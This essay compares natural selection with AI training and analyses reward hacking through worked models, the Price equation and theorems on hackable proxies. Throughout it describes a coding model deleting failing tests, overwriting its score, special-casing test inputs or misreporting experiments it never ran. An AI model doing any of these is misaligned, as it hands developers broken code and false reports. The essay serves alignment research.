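# Can Natural Selection Be Gamed? Real Reproduction, Measured Rewards and AI Training

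## The claim and the argument it answers

Natural selection and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems both change something gradually, according to how well earlier versions did. In nature, success is realized reproduction, the number of surviving copies or offspring that a gene or organism leaves, while in AI training it is a number that a program, model or person computes.

Small birds sometimes raise a cuckoo chick in place of their own young. If the chick thrives, the host may have done very well by the standard of its own instincts, but it leaves fewer offspring. This can be compared to a language model that developers are training to repair software. When a test of the program fails, the model can fix the fault or delete the test. If the scoring software only checks that no remaining test fails, deleting the test may earn the same reward as fixing the fault.

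One argument about AI safety is that a model in training can earn a good score without doing what its developers wanted, whereas no organism can fake realized reproduction. This is a response to the more optimistic argument that developers are far better placed than evolution was, because they can choose an objective and train a model on it directly. If the response is right, having an explicit objective is both an advantage and a weakness.

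### How selection changes a population

Selection happens wherever individuals vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variation affects how many offspring survive. Take a population of bacteria in which 1% carry a new gene variant, and suppose that carriers leave 1.05 surviving offspring for each one that the others leave. If p is the carriers' share of one generation, their share of the next is

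p′ = 1.05p / (1.05p + (1 − p)).

After one generation, the share of carriers has risen from 1% to about 1.05%, which hardly anyone would notice. But the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% every generation, so after about 95 generations carriers make up half the population.

The figure of 1.05, which biologists call a fitness, is a description after the fact, although it looks like a score. Biologists calculate it by counting descendants, and the population would change in the same way if nobody counted.

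Selection can increase a variant's share of the population without benefiting the species. In the discussion under Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a commenter called TekhneMakre described two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy of it makes every member of the species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. In a habitat that can hold only a limited number of individuals, A spreads to the whole species, even if extinction follows, and B vanishes. The claim that nobody can game selection therefore means only that a gene cannot spread without leaving copies, not that the result will be good for anyone.

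### How a training signal changes a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software adjusts the weights using a number called the training signal, which is a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. The program, model or person that computes this number is the evaluator.

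With a loss, the software works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss with respect to the weights),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it a great many times. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes the arrangement as two algorithms. To make an AI that plays Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one, the player, so that the player tends to improve. Natural selection likewise edits brains, by way of genes, and the parallel explains why people compare the two at all.

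A reward usually comes without a correct answer to compare against, so the software has the model try things. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at repairing a program. In two of them it deletes the failing test and scores 1; in the other six it makes an honest effort, fails, and scores 0. A common method subtracts the average score, here 0.25, from each result. The two deletions come out at +0.75 and the honest failures at −0.25. In symbols, each attempt a pushes the weights in proportion to

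(R(a) − average R) × slope of log π(a),

where R(a) is the reward for the attempt and π(a) is the probability that the model gave to it. Attempts with a positive result become more likely and the rest less likely. The reward enters this calculation as a bare number. Had the two successful attempts been real repairs, the arithmetic would have been the same. And had none of the eight attempts touched the test, there would have been no deletion to strengthen.

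Developers train language models with several kinds of signal, which differ in how much the model's output can influence the evidence the evaluator sees.

Prediction error on fixed text leaves the least room for gaming. The model reads a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and receives a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Somebody wrote the text beforehand, so nothing the model produces can change it. The model can memorize passages, and it will learn to predict the text's errors along with its truths, but it can lower its loss only by assigning higher probabilities to the words that actually follow.

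In automatic tests, software checks what the model writes, such as a program or the answer to a mathematical problem. These tests are cheap to run and consistent, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. If the model can also edit files on the computer where the tests run, it may be able to change the tests themselves.

Judgments come from people who compare or grade the model's outputs. Because people are slow, developers commonly train a second model to predict which outputs people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) describes that reward as approximating the preferences of human adults. The people and the second model both respond to how an answer looks, which the model in training can strongly influence. In 2023, developers usually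 trained models on text prediction and then on human feedback. They have since added much more reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check.

### Reward hacking and its forms

The intended goal is what the developers want the system to do, whether or not the evaluator measures it. When that goal is hard to measure, they use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in its place. For example, "no remaining test fails" is a proxy for "the program works". Reward hacking is getting a high training signal without achieving the intended goal, and it takes three forms.

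Loophole use means passing the evaluator's test as written, but in a way the developers did not want. If the tests for a sorting program try it on three particular lists, a model can write a program that returns the three expected answers but cannot sort any other list. The program is real, and the tests run on it unaltered.

In misreporting, the model gives the evaluator false evidence about what it did. For example, a model might report an experiment it never ran, and a human grader who cannot check this might give the answer a higher score for thoroughness.

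Tampering means changing the process that computes or records the training signal. Examples include deleting a failing test and overwriting the file that holds the score.

None of this requires a wish to cheat. In the example of the eight attempts, the update would have made deletion more likely even if the two deletions had been accidents.

### The optimists' contrast

People who expect advanced AI to go badly often argue from human evolution. Natural selection favored genes that left many copies, but it produced people who invented contraception once they had the means. By analogy, an AI system trained toward one goal may end up pursuing another. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between invented debaters, the pessimist defends the comparison by saying that human evolution is our only example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. In *Quick takes on “AI is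 easy to control”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) adds that good behavior from AI systems so far offers little reassurance, just as the fact that squirrels have not invented birth control tells us little about what smarter squirrels would do.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the comparison altogether. The "sharp left turn" is the prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly jump while the methods for keeping its aims in line with human ones stop working. The post won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the win prompted a critical reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*.

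Pope bases his argument on how brains and genes change. A brain learns throughout its life, and at two updates a second for twenty years, he estimates about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Selection adjusts the genes once in that time, and what the brain learned is lost at death. Humans advanced rapidly when culture let them pass on some of their learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He sees no similarly large amount of wasted learning in AI development that a small change could put to use.

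According to Pope, the same mechanism explains why people do not pursue genetic fitness. The brain's reward circuits do not reward fitness itself, and selection does not correct an animal's mistaken learning during its lifetime. Pope thinks no sane developer would recreate this situation, which would require building an inner learner whose loss left out human values, giving it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process had, and letting it run without supervision.

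Pope had already made the point about control in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to an interview with Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI. He argues there that selection can shape the learning process and the reward circuits but cannot act on values directly, and that early humans could not have come to value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can influence only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. Gradient descent, by contrast, works directly on what the system values and how it thinks, in his view.

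Nora Belrose and Pope extended the argument in *AI is easy to control* (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They call AI systems "white boxes" because developers can read and alter every weight of a model, whereas parents and teachers can influence a brain only from outside. Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the model's memory each time. If a model were secretly planning murder, Belrose and Pope argue, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuits behind the plan and turn them to improving performance. They write that with AIs "we are the innate reward system", a line that Byrnes quotes and says he doesn't understand. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose explained that developers directly update the AI's neural circuitry, while a parent can use only rewards and punishments.

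Soares objected that having the weights is a long way from understanding them. Pope replied in the same discussion that the essay's point concerned optimization, namely that a method that works on the inside of a system controls it better than one that works from outside, even if nobody knows how the system functions internally. That seems right. Gradient descent can push a model toward a better score with a precision that selection cannot match. But the murder example depends on the plan hurting performance, which here means whatever the training signal measures.

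### The reversal

Developers want a program that works or an answer that is honest, but the update formula uses a measurement made by an evaluator with limited evidence, and that measurement can be high for the wrong reasons. If the evaluator gives high marks to behavior the developers did not want, training will strengthen that behavior once the model happens to produce it, and a more precise optimizer will strengthen it more efficiently. Natural selection has no such evaluator. A cuckoo chick can supply the cues that trigger a host bird's feeding instinct, but the count of the host's own offspring does not depend on what any creature perceives.

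This argument starts from most of the optimists' premises, including that training differs from evolution and that developers have more control, but it places the problem in what developers control. Pope objects to evolutionary analogies in general on the grounds that one cannot forecast AI from a process with different causes. His objection does not apply to this argument, which rests on a difference between the two processes. It does apply to the evidence, because only studying AI systems, not biology, can establish how often they game their rewards or how much harm results.

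The disagreement is clearer in the example of ice cream. Pope explains in *My Objections* that people like ice cream because selection gave them circuits that reward sugar, fat and salt, and that each helping strengthens the taste. His lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He allows that this may not be easy, because modern methods often use learned reward functions "whose exact contours are unknown to their creators." Much of the reversal rests on that concession. An evaluator has to recognize bad actions to withhold reward from them, and in the case of the deleted test, the developers' software rewarded a deletion they had never decided to reward, because it could not distinguish a deletion from a repair.

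Other parts of the argument come from people with different purposes. Byrnes, predicting how engineers would build a brain-like AI, wrote that they would insert their own reward function, starting with "whatever is easy and obvious" and continuing by trial and error. The forum post *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, which concerns AI far more capable than people, contrasts training with raising a child. Parents don't have to specify everything they value, partly because a child is unlikely to find very clever ways to get rewards from them. An AI system needs a target, and the post's author believes nobody knows how to specify a safe one for a superintelligence.

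In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra describes how an imagined model, Alex, might exploit its evaluation. It might misreport by playing on the biases or ignorance of the people who grade it, or tamper with the reward through "security holes" in the way the reward is produced. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the contrast with evolution more explicit, treating real selection as an outer loss that nobody can cheat. Optimists do not dismiss the problem. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *My Objections*, participants argue over whether building an AI that "doesn't game your specifications" is the proper research question or a phrase that hides most of the difficulty.

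The reversal succeeds only if two claims are true. The first is that natural selection is immune to gaming. That depends partly on whether selection has a target that anything could game, which Cannell and Byrnes have disagreed about, and partly on whether genes or organisms ever prosper by what deserves to be called cheating. The second is that, if selection is immune, explicit objectives are worse overall. This does not follow from the first, because selection favors whatever leaves copies, which is not what any developer is aiming for, and nobody can revise its criterion when the results are bad. A developer who finds that a model has been deleting tests can rewrite the evaluator and train again, though whether such repairs keep up with new ways around them is an empirical question.

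## Whether natural selection has a target that could be gamed

Written out in steps, the case for selection's immunity and training's weakness looks like this:

1. Natural selection acts on realized reproduction.
2. No gene or organism can tamper with realized reproduction or misreport it.
3. AI training acts on a measured signal.
4. A model can tamper with a measured signal, or raise it by misreporting.
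5. AI objectives are therefore easier to game than natural selection is.

The list leaves out loophole use. The omission matters, because loophole use depends on somebody's having wanted something, and natural selection has no developers.

### What selection acts on

The claim that selection acts on realized reproduction is close to a definition, but it needs a correction for luck. Suppose gray and brown squirrels in a wood survive equally well, and lightning kills several brown ones before they breed. The gray share rises because gray squirrels left more young, but their color had nothing to do with it. Biologists call this drift, and some philosophers define fitness as a tendency to leave offspring, which excludes such accidents. However fitness is defined, realized reproduction determines how the population changes, and selection is the part of that change that inherited differences explain.

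*Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness. One of them, inclusive fitness, also credits a gene with the help its carriers give to relatives who share it. The paper argues that fitness measures how intense selection is under all four definitions. That would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

It is harder to say which copies count. Cannell counts the total number of copies of the genes that define a species, and by that measure he puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. His critics in the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* count a gene's share of the population instead. One participant objected that a gene would then score perfectly even if it cut the population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it. *Evolution's selection target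 depends on your weighting* raises a similar difficulty about organisms, because evolution also made bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than people do.

Byrnes took the point further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He wrote that the history of life so far is exactly what one would expect from an algorithm that maximizes copies held in literal DNA molecules, and equally from one that also counts copies in accurate simulations, or in any material that works like DNA. We therefore can't use that history to determine which standard was the "real" one. If people someday move their minds onto computers and give up biology, the outcome will be a total failure by the narrowest standard and possibly a triumph by the others.

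This makes it doubtful that natural selection has a single target. It doesn't undermine the premise as a description of a mechanism, since whether copies get made doesn't depend on how anyone counts them.

### Sotala's argument that fitness is not the target

Kaj Sotala denied that natural selection has a target that could be gamed in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines breeding moths because he likes pale ones. Their color depends on a single gene with a light version and a dark version, and every moth carries two copies. Of his first 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all of the moths with two light copies, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of those with two dark copies. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

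The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%, and average fitness will keep rising as it spreads. But Sotala says it would be odd to describe the breeder as breeding for fitness. He was breeding for paleness, and the two fitness figures measure how strongly he favored it. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the conspicuous moths.

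In nature, the favored trait also keeps changing. Pale peppered moths did best in England until factory soot blackened the cities, then dark ones did, then pale ones again once the air cleared. Sotala describes bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote. While they are rare, the poison helps them by killing competitors. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it do better. With no poison around, making the antidote wastes energy too. When no bacteria have the antidote, a poisoner can invade and the cycle starts again.

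Sotala asked whether human history predicts that AI systems will abandon the goals developers train into them, and he thought the history was, if anything, mildly reassuring. People still want most of the things that selection favored wanting, and developers can hold their criterion constant, which nature does not. His argument also matters for the question of gaming, because if fitness only measures the strength of selection, then "realized reproduction" names the process by which traits spread, and it is misleading to treat it as an objective that organisms succeed or fail at.

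Several commenters replied that one description covers all the changing traits. An animal lineage that grows long fur in cold periods and short fur in warm ones has faced the same demand throughout, for fur suited to the temperature, and reproductive fitness extends that kind of conditional demand to every circumstance. Another commenter compared natural selection to the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which might reward a tactic early on and stop rewarding it once opponents have learned the defense, though the objective is still to win. Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

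That answer seems weak, since a good Go program must also play a move in one situation and avoid it in another. Sotala argues more convincingly that AlphaGo's rewards push steadily toward one kind of final board, whereas selection gave people a mixture of drives, only some of which concern children.

### Whether a reward must be a proxy

Cannell and Byrnes disagreed over whether evolution is a form of reinforcement learning. Byrnes quoted a textbook that defines reinforcement learning as using observed rewards to find the best policy. He argued that evolution fits this definition, with inclusive fitness as the reward and the genome as the policy. Cannell thought this made the term cover every kind of optimization. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he wrote that the reward function sets reinforcement learning apart, and that it is "inherently a proxy". In his view, engineers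 design a reward function to approximate what they want, and natural selection built one into brains to approximate reproduction, but evolution itself has none. He likened evolution's direction to a tendency in physics, with replicators replicating much as entropy increases.

Byrnes answered with the example of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its reward depends only on whether it won, and he called winning "a complete and perfect description" of what its makers wanted. Cannell granted that a game can supply its own reward, so that proxy and goal are identical, but thought the case hardly interesting because people engineered the game and its reward channel. For robots, self-driving cars and general AI, he said, designing the right reward is much of the challenge.

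Byrnes is right about definitions, because one counterexample is enough to refute "inherently". Whether a reward is a proxy depends on what its makers want. If DeepMind had wanted games that would teach human students, the same reward for winning would have been a proxy, and perhaps a poor one.

AlphaZero is also safe from gaming for two separate reasons. The rules of the game define winning completely, so there are no loopholes to use. And the program can only make legal moves, so it cannot reach the code that decides who won. If its makers let it write to the computer's memory, it could tamper with the result, even though the definition of winning would still be perfect. Cannell's reservation is a fair warning about how far the example extends, although proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows, offer something similar for work of real value.

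The premise that models can tamper or misreport holds for many training signals but not all. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* quotes, places the computation of reward outside the agent and says it "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily." This is a rule for setting up the problem, and developers break it whenever they let a coding agent edit its own tests.

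### The triviality objection

A student who memorizes old exam papers has gamed the exam, because the school wanted the student to understand the subject. Without that aim, the student would only have scored well. The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* models this with one function for true utility and another for the proxy. Proxy failure occurs, roughly, when increasing the proxy eventually lowers true utility, as when a university department maximizes its number of publications by flooding journals with variations of the same paper. Proxy failure is undefined in this model without a true utility function.

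Evolution seems to lack any such second function. Under an influential definition, an optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores high on an objective represented inside it. The people who proposed this definition thought evolution fit it, but *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues that it does not. If evolution has no goal apart from what spreads, then saying that nobody can game it may be like saying that nobody can cheat erosion, which leaves behind whichever rocks last.

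A critic of Cannell made the related complaint that defining a search's target as whatever it produced makes misalignment impossible by definition. Cannell invites this complaint by defining evolution's utility function as whatever quantity its changes tend to increase. He denies that his view rules out misalignment, since it would count a species that became too clever to reproduce and died out as a failure. But that judges the outcome by whether the species survives, and selection among genes does not work by that standard.

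The second half of the objection concerns AI. In the discussion of Sotala's post, one commenter asked why the loss function should count as a real objective when fitness does not. Each training step only moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of data, much as selection only spreads whatever is spreading now. Another commenter pointed out that reward, as a multiplier in the update, measures the strength of the update just as fitness measures the strength of selection. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* discusses the view that reward shapes a network's habits of thought without being the network's goal, and its title attributes that goal to the researchers instead. On this view, a model that deletes a test has not gamed the update, because the attempt received a high reward and the weights changed accordingly.

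Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety organization, follows the chain from reward to lasting influence more closely. A fitness-seeker is a hypothetical AI that wants whatever makes its own motives survive training and shape the deployed system, or wants something just short of that. One variety wants reward on the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Another wants a high return on each action, because basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action at time t according to

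G(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …,

where each r is a reward and γ discounts later ones. If three actions bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, their returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Language models commonly receive one reward at the end, without discounting, and then every action has the same return. A third variety wants influence itself, and would give up reward to keep it.

Redwood does not expect real systems to fit these types neatly. The distinctions are still useful because they show that "training signal" can mean the test results, the logged reward or the reward used to update the weights. A model could in principle alter only the last of these. Redwood describes a model that does this while the tests still fail and the logged reward stays low.

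The closest counterpart to realized reproduction is the last step in this chain, where some patterns in the network persist and others fade. This step can't be gamed, because a pattern either persists or it doesn't. The numbered argument therefore compares the last step of evolution with an earlier step of training. Both processes can be gamed at earlier steps, such as a bird's feeding instinct or a model's reward, but neither can be gamed at the last step.

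### Events and records

The best reply accepts that evolution has no goal, and therefore no loopholes to exploit, but distinguishes loophole use from tampering and misreporting. Those require a record that is separate from the event and determines what happens next. In training, software runs the tests, writes down a result, turns it into a number and passes the number to the update. The record can change at any of these points while the event stays the same. Selection has no separate record, because the surviving offspring are both the event and what the next generation consists of.

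Suppose a shop's software charges some customers twice. The developers want it to charge everyone once, and one of their tests, which places a sample order, fails. The evaluator gives 1 if no test fails and 0 otherwise. A model makes five attempts, and four score 1, so the average score is 0.8. The table compares these attempts with two outcomes for a bird.

| Case | Intended goal | Training signal | Actual update |
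|---|---|---|---|
| The model repairs the fault | Met | 1 | Attempt strengthened (+0.2) |
| The model makes the software recognize the sample order and charge it once | Not met | 1; the test really passes | Attempt strengthened (+0.2) |
| The model deletes the failing test | Not met | 1; no remaining test fails | Attempt strengthened (+0.2) |
| The model overwrites the score | Not met | 1 in place of 0 | Attempt strengthened (+0.2) |
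| The model tries honestly and fails | Not met | 0 | Attempt weakened (−0.8) |
| The bird raises three young of its own | None | None | Three more birds carry copies of its genes |
| The bird raises a cuckoo and loses its own brood | None | None | No new copies that season |

The first four attempts change the weights in the same way, although only one of them repaired anything. The bird has no comparable option, because it cannot pass its genes to chicks that do not exist. The instincts that a cuckoo exploits are records of a sort, but they guide only the bird's behavior.

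The reply does not cover the sample-order trick, where the test did pass and the record is accurate. That attempt counts as gaming only because the developers wanted something the test did not cover, so better record-keeping would not help. It would help with the overwritten score, and some theorists have tried to specify what a trustworthy process would look like. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* considers agents that learn what to pursue while they are acting. It calls the learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it toward a reward that is easier to earn, and "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Engineers would have to build that property into an AI system, whereas natural selection does not learn a reward, so it has no such process to rig.

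The premise that nobody can tamper with or misreport realized reproduction therefore survives, and it is more than the tautology that survivors survive. Meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm, is the hardest case for it, but even a driving gene spreads only by leaving real copies. The conclusion that AI objectives are "easier to game" should be narrowed to the claim that training, unlike selection, can reward a false record, because evolution has no counterpart to exploiting a loophole. How much this difference matters depends on what a model can alter. AlphaZero could not alter its score, but a coding agent with permission to edit its tests can change the evidence in a single step.

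## What mathematical models show about measured and real outcomes

A small model shows how much a false record can matter. Suppose an AI model has two ways of repairing programs. Honest work passes the tests 30% of the time and really succeeds 30% of the time. A hack, such as deleting whichever test fails, passes 95% of the time but really succeeds only 5% of the time. At first the AI model uses the hack in 1% of its attempts. After each round, training multiplies each strategy's share by its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

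new share of the hack = old share × hack's score / average score of all attempts.

This is the same rule as for the bacteria earlier, with scores in place of fitness. The ratio of hacks to honest attempts grows by a factor of about 3.17 each round (0.95/0.30) if the scores are test results, but falls to a sixth of its previous value each round if they are real successes.

| Round | Hack's share when training on tests | Attempts that then pass | Attempts that then really succeed | Hack's share when training on real success |
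|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 31% | 30% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 3% | 32% | 29% | 1 in 600 |
| 2 | 9% | 36% | 28% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 3 | 24% | 46% | 24% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 17% | 1 in 128,000 |
| 5 | 76% | 80% | 11% | 1 in 770,000 |

The test pass rate rose from 31% to 80% while real success fell from 30% to 11%, so developers who watched only the tests would miss the decline. The optimizer is the same in both cases, so whether it can game the feedback depends on the feedback itself.

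The model doesn't allow new strategies to appear. It also leaves out luck, because it uses average scores, as if each round contained infinitely many attempts.

### The Price equation with a score in place of offspring

Biologists have a general formula for this kind of change, named after the geneticist George Price. For any measurable trait z,

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's mean, and Δz is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts offspring at some later time, including the individual itself if it is still alive. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* calls the covariance term "selection" and the other term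 "transmission", which is the change that occurs because offspring don't perfectly resemble their parents.

Let z be 1 for a hack and 0 for honest work, so that the average of z is the hack's share, p. If copies are exact, only the covariance remains, and with two strategies it equals

p(1 − p) × (hack's score − honest score) / average score.

If selection is based on real success, the hack's share changes in the first round by 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.05 − 0.30) / 0.2975, or about −0.008, so it falls from 1% to 0.17%. If selection is based on test results, the change is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.95 − 0.30) / 0.3065, or about +0.021, so the share rises from 1% to 3.1%.

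Price's equation is a mathematical identity, so a score can legitimately replace the offspring count in it. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the equation applies to any characteristic of any two sets of entities separated in time or space. But *Price's equation made clear* warns that not every covariance describes selection. For selection to occur, the score has to determine how many copies are made. Scores on a test that isn't used in training may correlate with many habits without spreading any of them.

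The effect of measurement can be separated out. If s is an attempt's test score divided by the average test score, and w is the same ratio for real success, then

Cov(s, z) = Cov(w, z) + Cov(s − w, z).

In the first round, this is 0.021 = −0.008 + 0.029. The last term is the contribution of the measurement error, which depends on whether the error is correlated with the trait. If the tests overrated every attempt by the same factor, s would equal w and the error would have no effect. Errors unrelated to strategy average out over many attempts. Errors do harm when they are more common with one strategy than another. In natural selection this term is zero because only actual offspring count.

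*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) simulates selection on scores in human institutions, such as laboratories competing on publication counts. Competitors with low scores risk elimination, and copies of the winners replace them. Braganza represents the quality of a proxy by the angle between it and the goal. The effect on the goal of working only for the proxy is the cosine of that angle, which is +0.5 at 60 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and −0.5 at 120 degrees. In the simulations, corruption settles at a level that depends on this angle and on how much competitors care about the goal for its own sake.

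A hack can have a positive effect and still make real outcomes worse as it spreads. In the worked model, the hack really succeeds 5% of the time, but its spread cut real success by almost two thirds because it displaced better work.

### Which proxies are safe to maximize

If imperfect scores can do this, it would help to know which imperfections are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

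J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if no pair of policies allows such a switch.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. That proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than a set the owner prefers. Whether a simplification is safe can depend on small differences in the rooms' values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts every room equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the two less valuable rooms above the kitchen alone, although the owner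 values the kitchen more.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom ranks a robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, above one that cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first robot 0.5 a day and the second 0, but the first is worth 0.5 a day to its owner and the second is worth 1.

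Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include some policy together with all small variations on it, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same reward, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless the weights of two such sums point in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The result also holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

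With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the proof of this exception, which fails if the policies' patterns of behavior all lie on a single line. The exception probably doesn't help much with language models, because their words are sampled from probabilities that can change by tiny amounts.

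The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Under its very strict definition, a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find that reversal or the loss would be trivial. Skalse and colleagues note that a reversal can involve a very good policy with a low proxy score, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they do not expect to happen. They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and rates of hacking have to be measured in experiments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not tell us whether the trained policy will be good, bad or catastrophic.

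Recent work has extended the theorem and proposed looser standards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the theorem from a more general result that also covers learned simulations of the world, so it applies to attempts to avoid bad tests by scoring an AI system on predicted outcomes. If a simulation's ranking of policies differs at all from their real ranking, some policy looks better than another in the simulation but is worse in reality, again assuming that small variations are available.

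The same paper calculates how far ahead a system can plan before such reversals become large. Let δ be the simulation's largest error about the probabilities of what happens next, and ε the size of reversal that developers will tolerate. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the safe planning horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and an error of 1%, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends H to 101 steps, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy increases foresight only about ninefold.

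Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a standard that is easier for developers to meet, requiring only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that some base policy encounters. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its repaired reward is not hackable in this sense.

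The worked model shows that test results can correlate strongly with real success before training and still reward a policy that rarely succeeds. Suppose honest attempts pass the tests exactly when they succeed, and any hack that succeeds also passes. Among the first attempts, 99% of which are honest, the correlation between passing and succeeding is about 0.98, which would give developers good reason to trust the tests. But a policy that always hacks has the highest pass rate, and it succeeds only 5% of the time, compared with almost 30% at the start. After five rounds of training, the correlation has fallen to about 0.18. The tests haven't changed, but training has made hacks more common, and hacks often pass without succeeding.

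### What happens to features that the proxy omits

Measured and real outcomes can diverge without deceit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that measure some things accurately and leave others out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people always want more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. A robot receives a proxy that increases with some of these attributes and ignores the rest.

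"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by reducing an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to increase a measured one.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four amounts, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. Further optimization lowers the total to 14.1, with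 about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers methods that steer a finished model's answers toward a higher proxy score, with one setting that controls how strongly they steer. Under quite general conditions, as the steering gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. Developers can therefore hope for a best setting, but they need some independent evidence about the true reward to find it.

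Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimization makes outcomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, pushing the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and some attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs are enough to meet the first requirement. The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that optimization continues to the end, so it doesn't apply if people can revise the proxy along the way.

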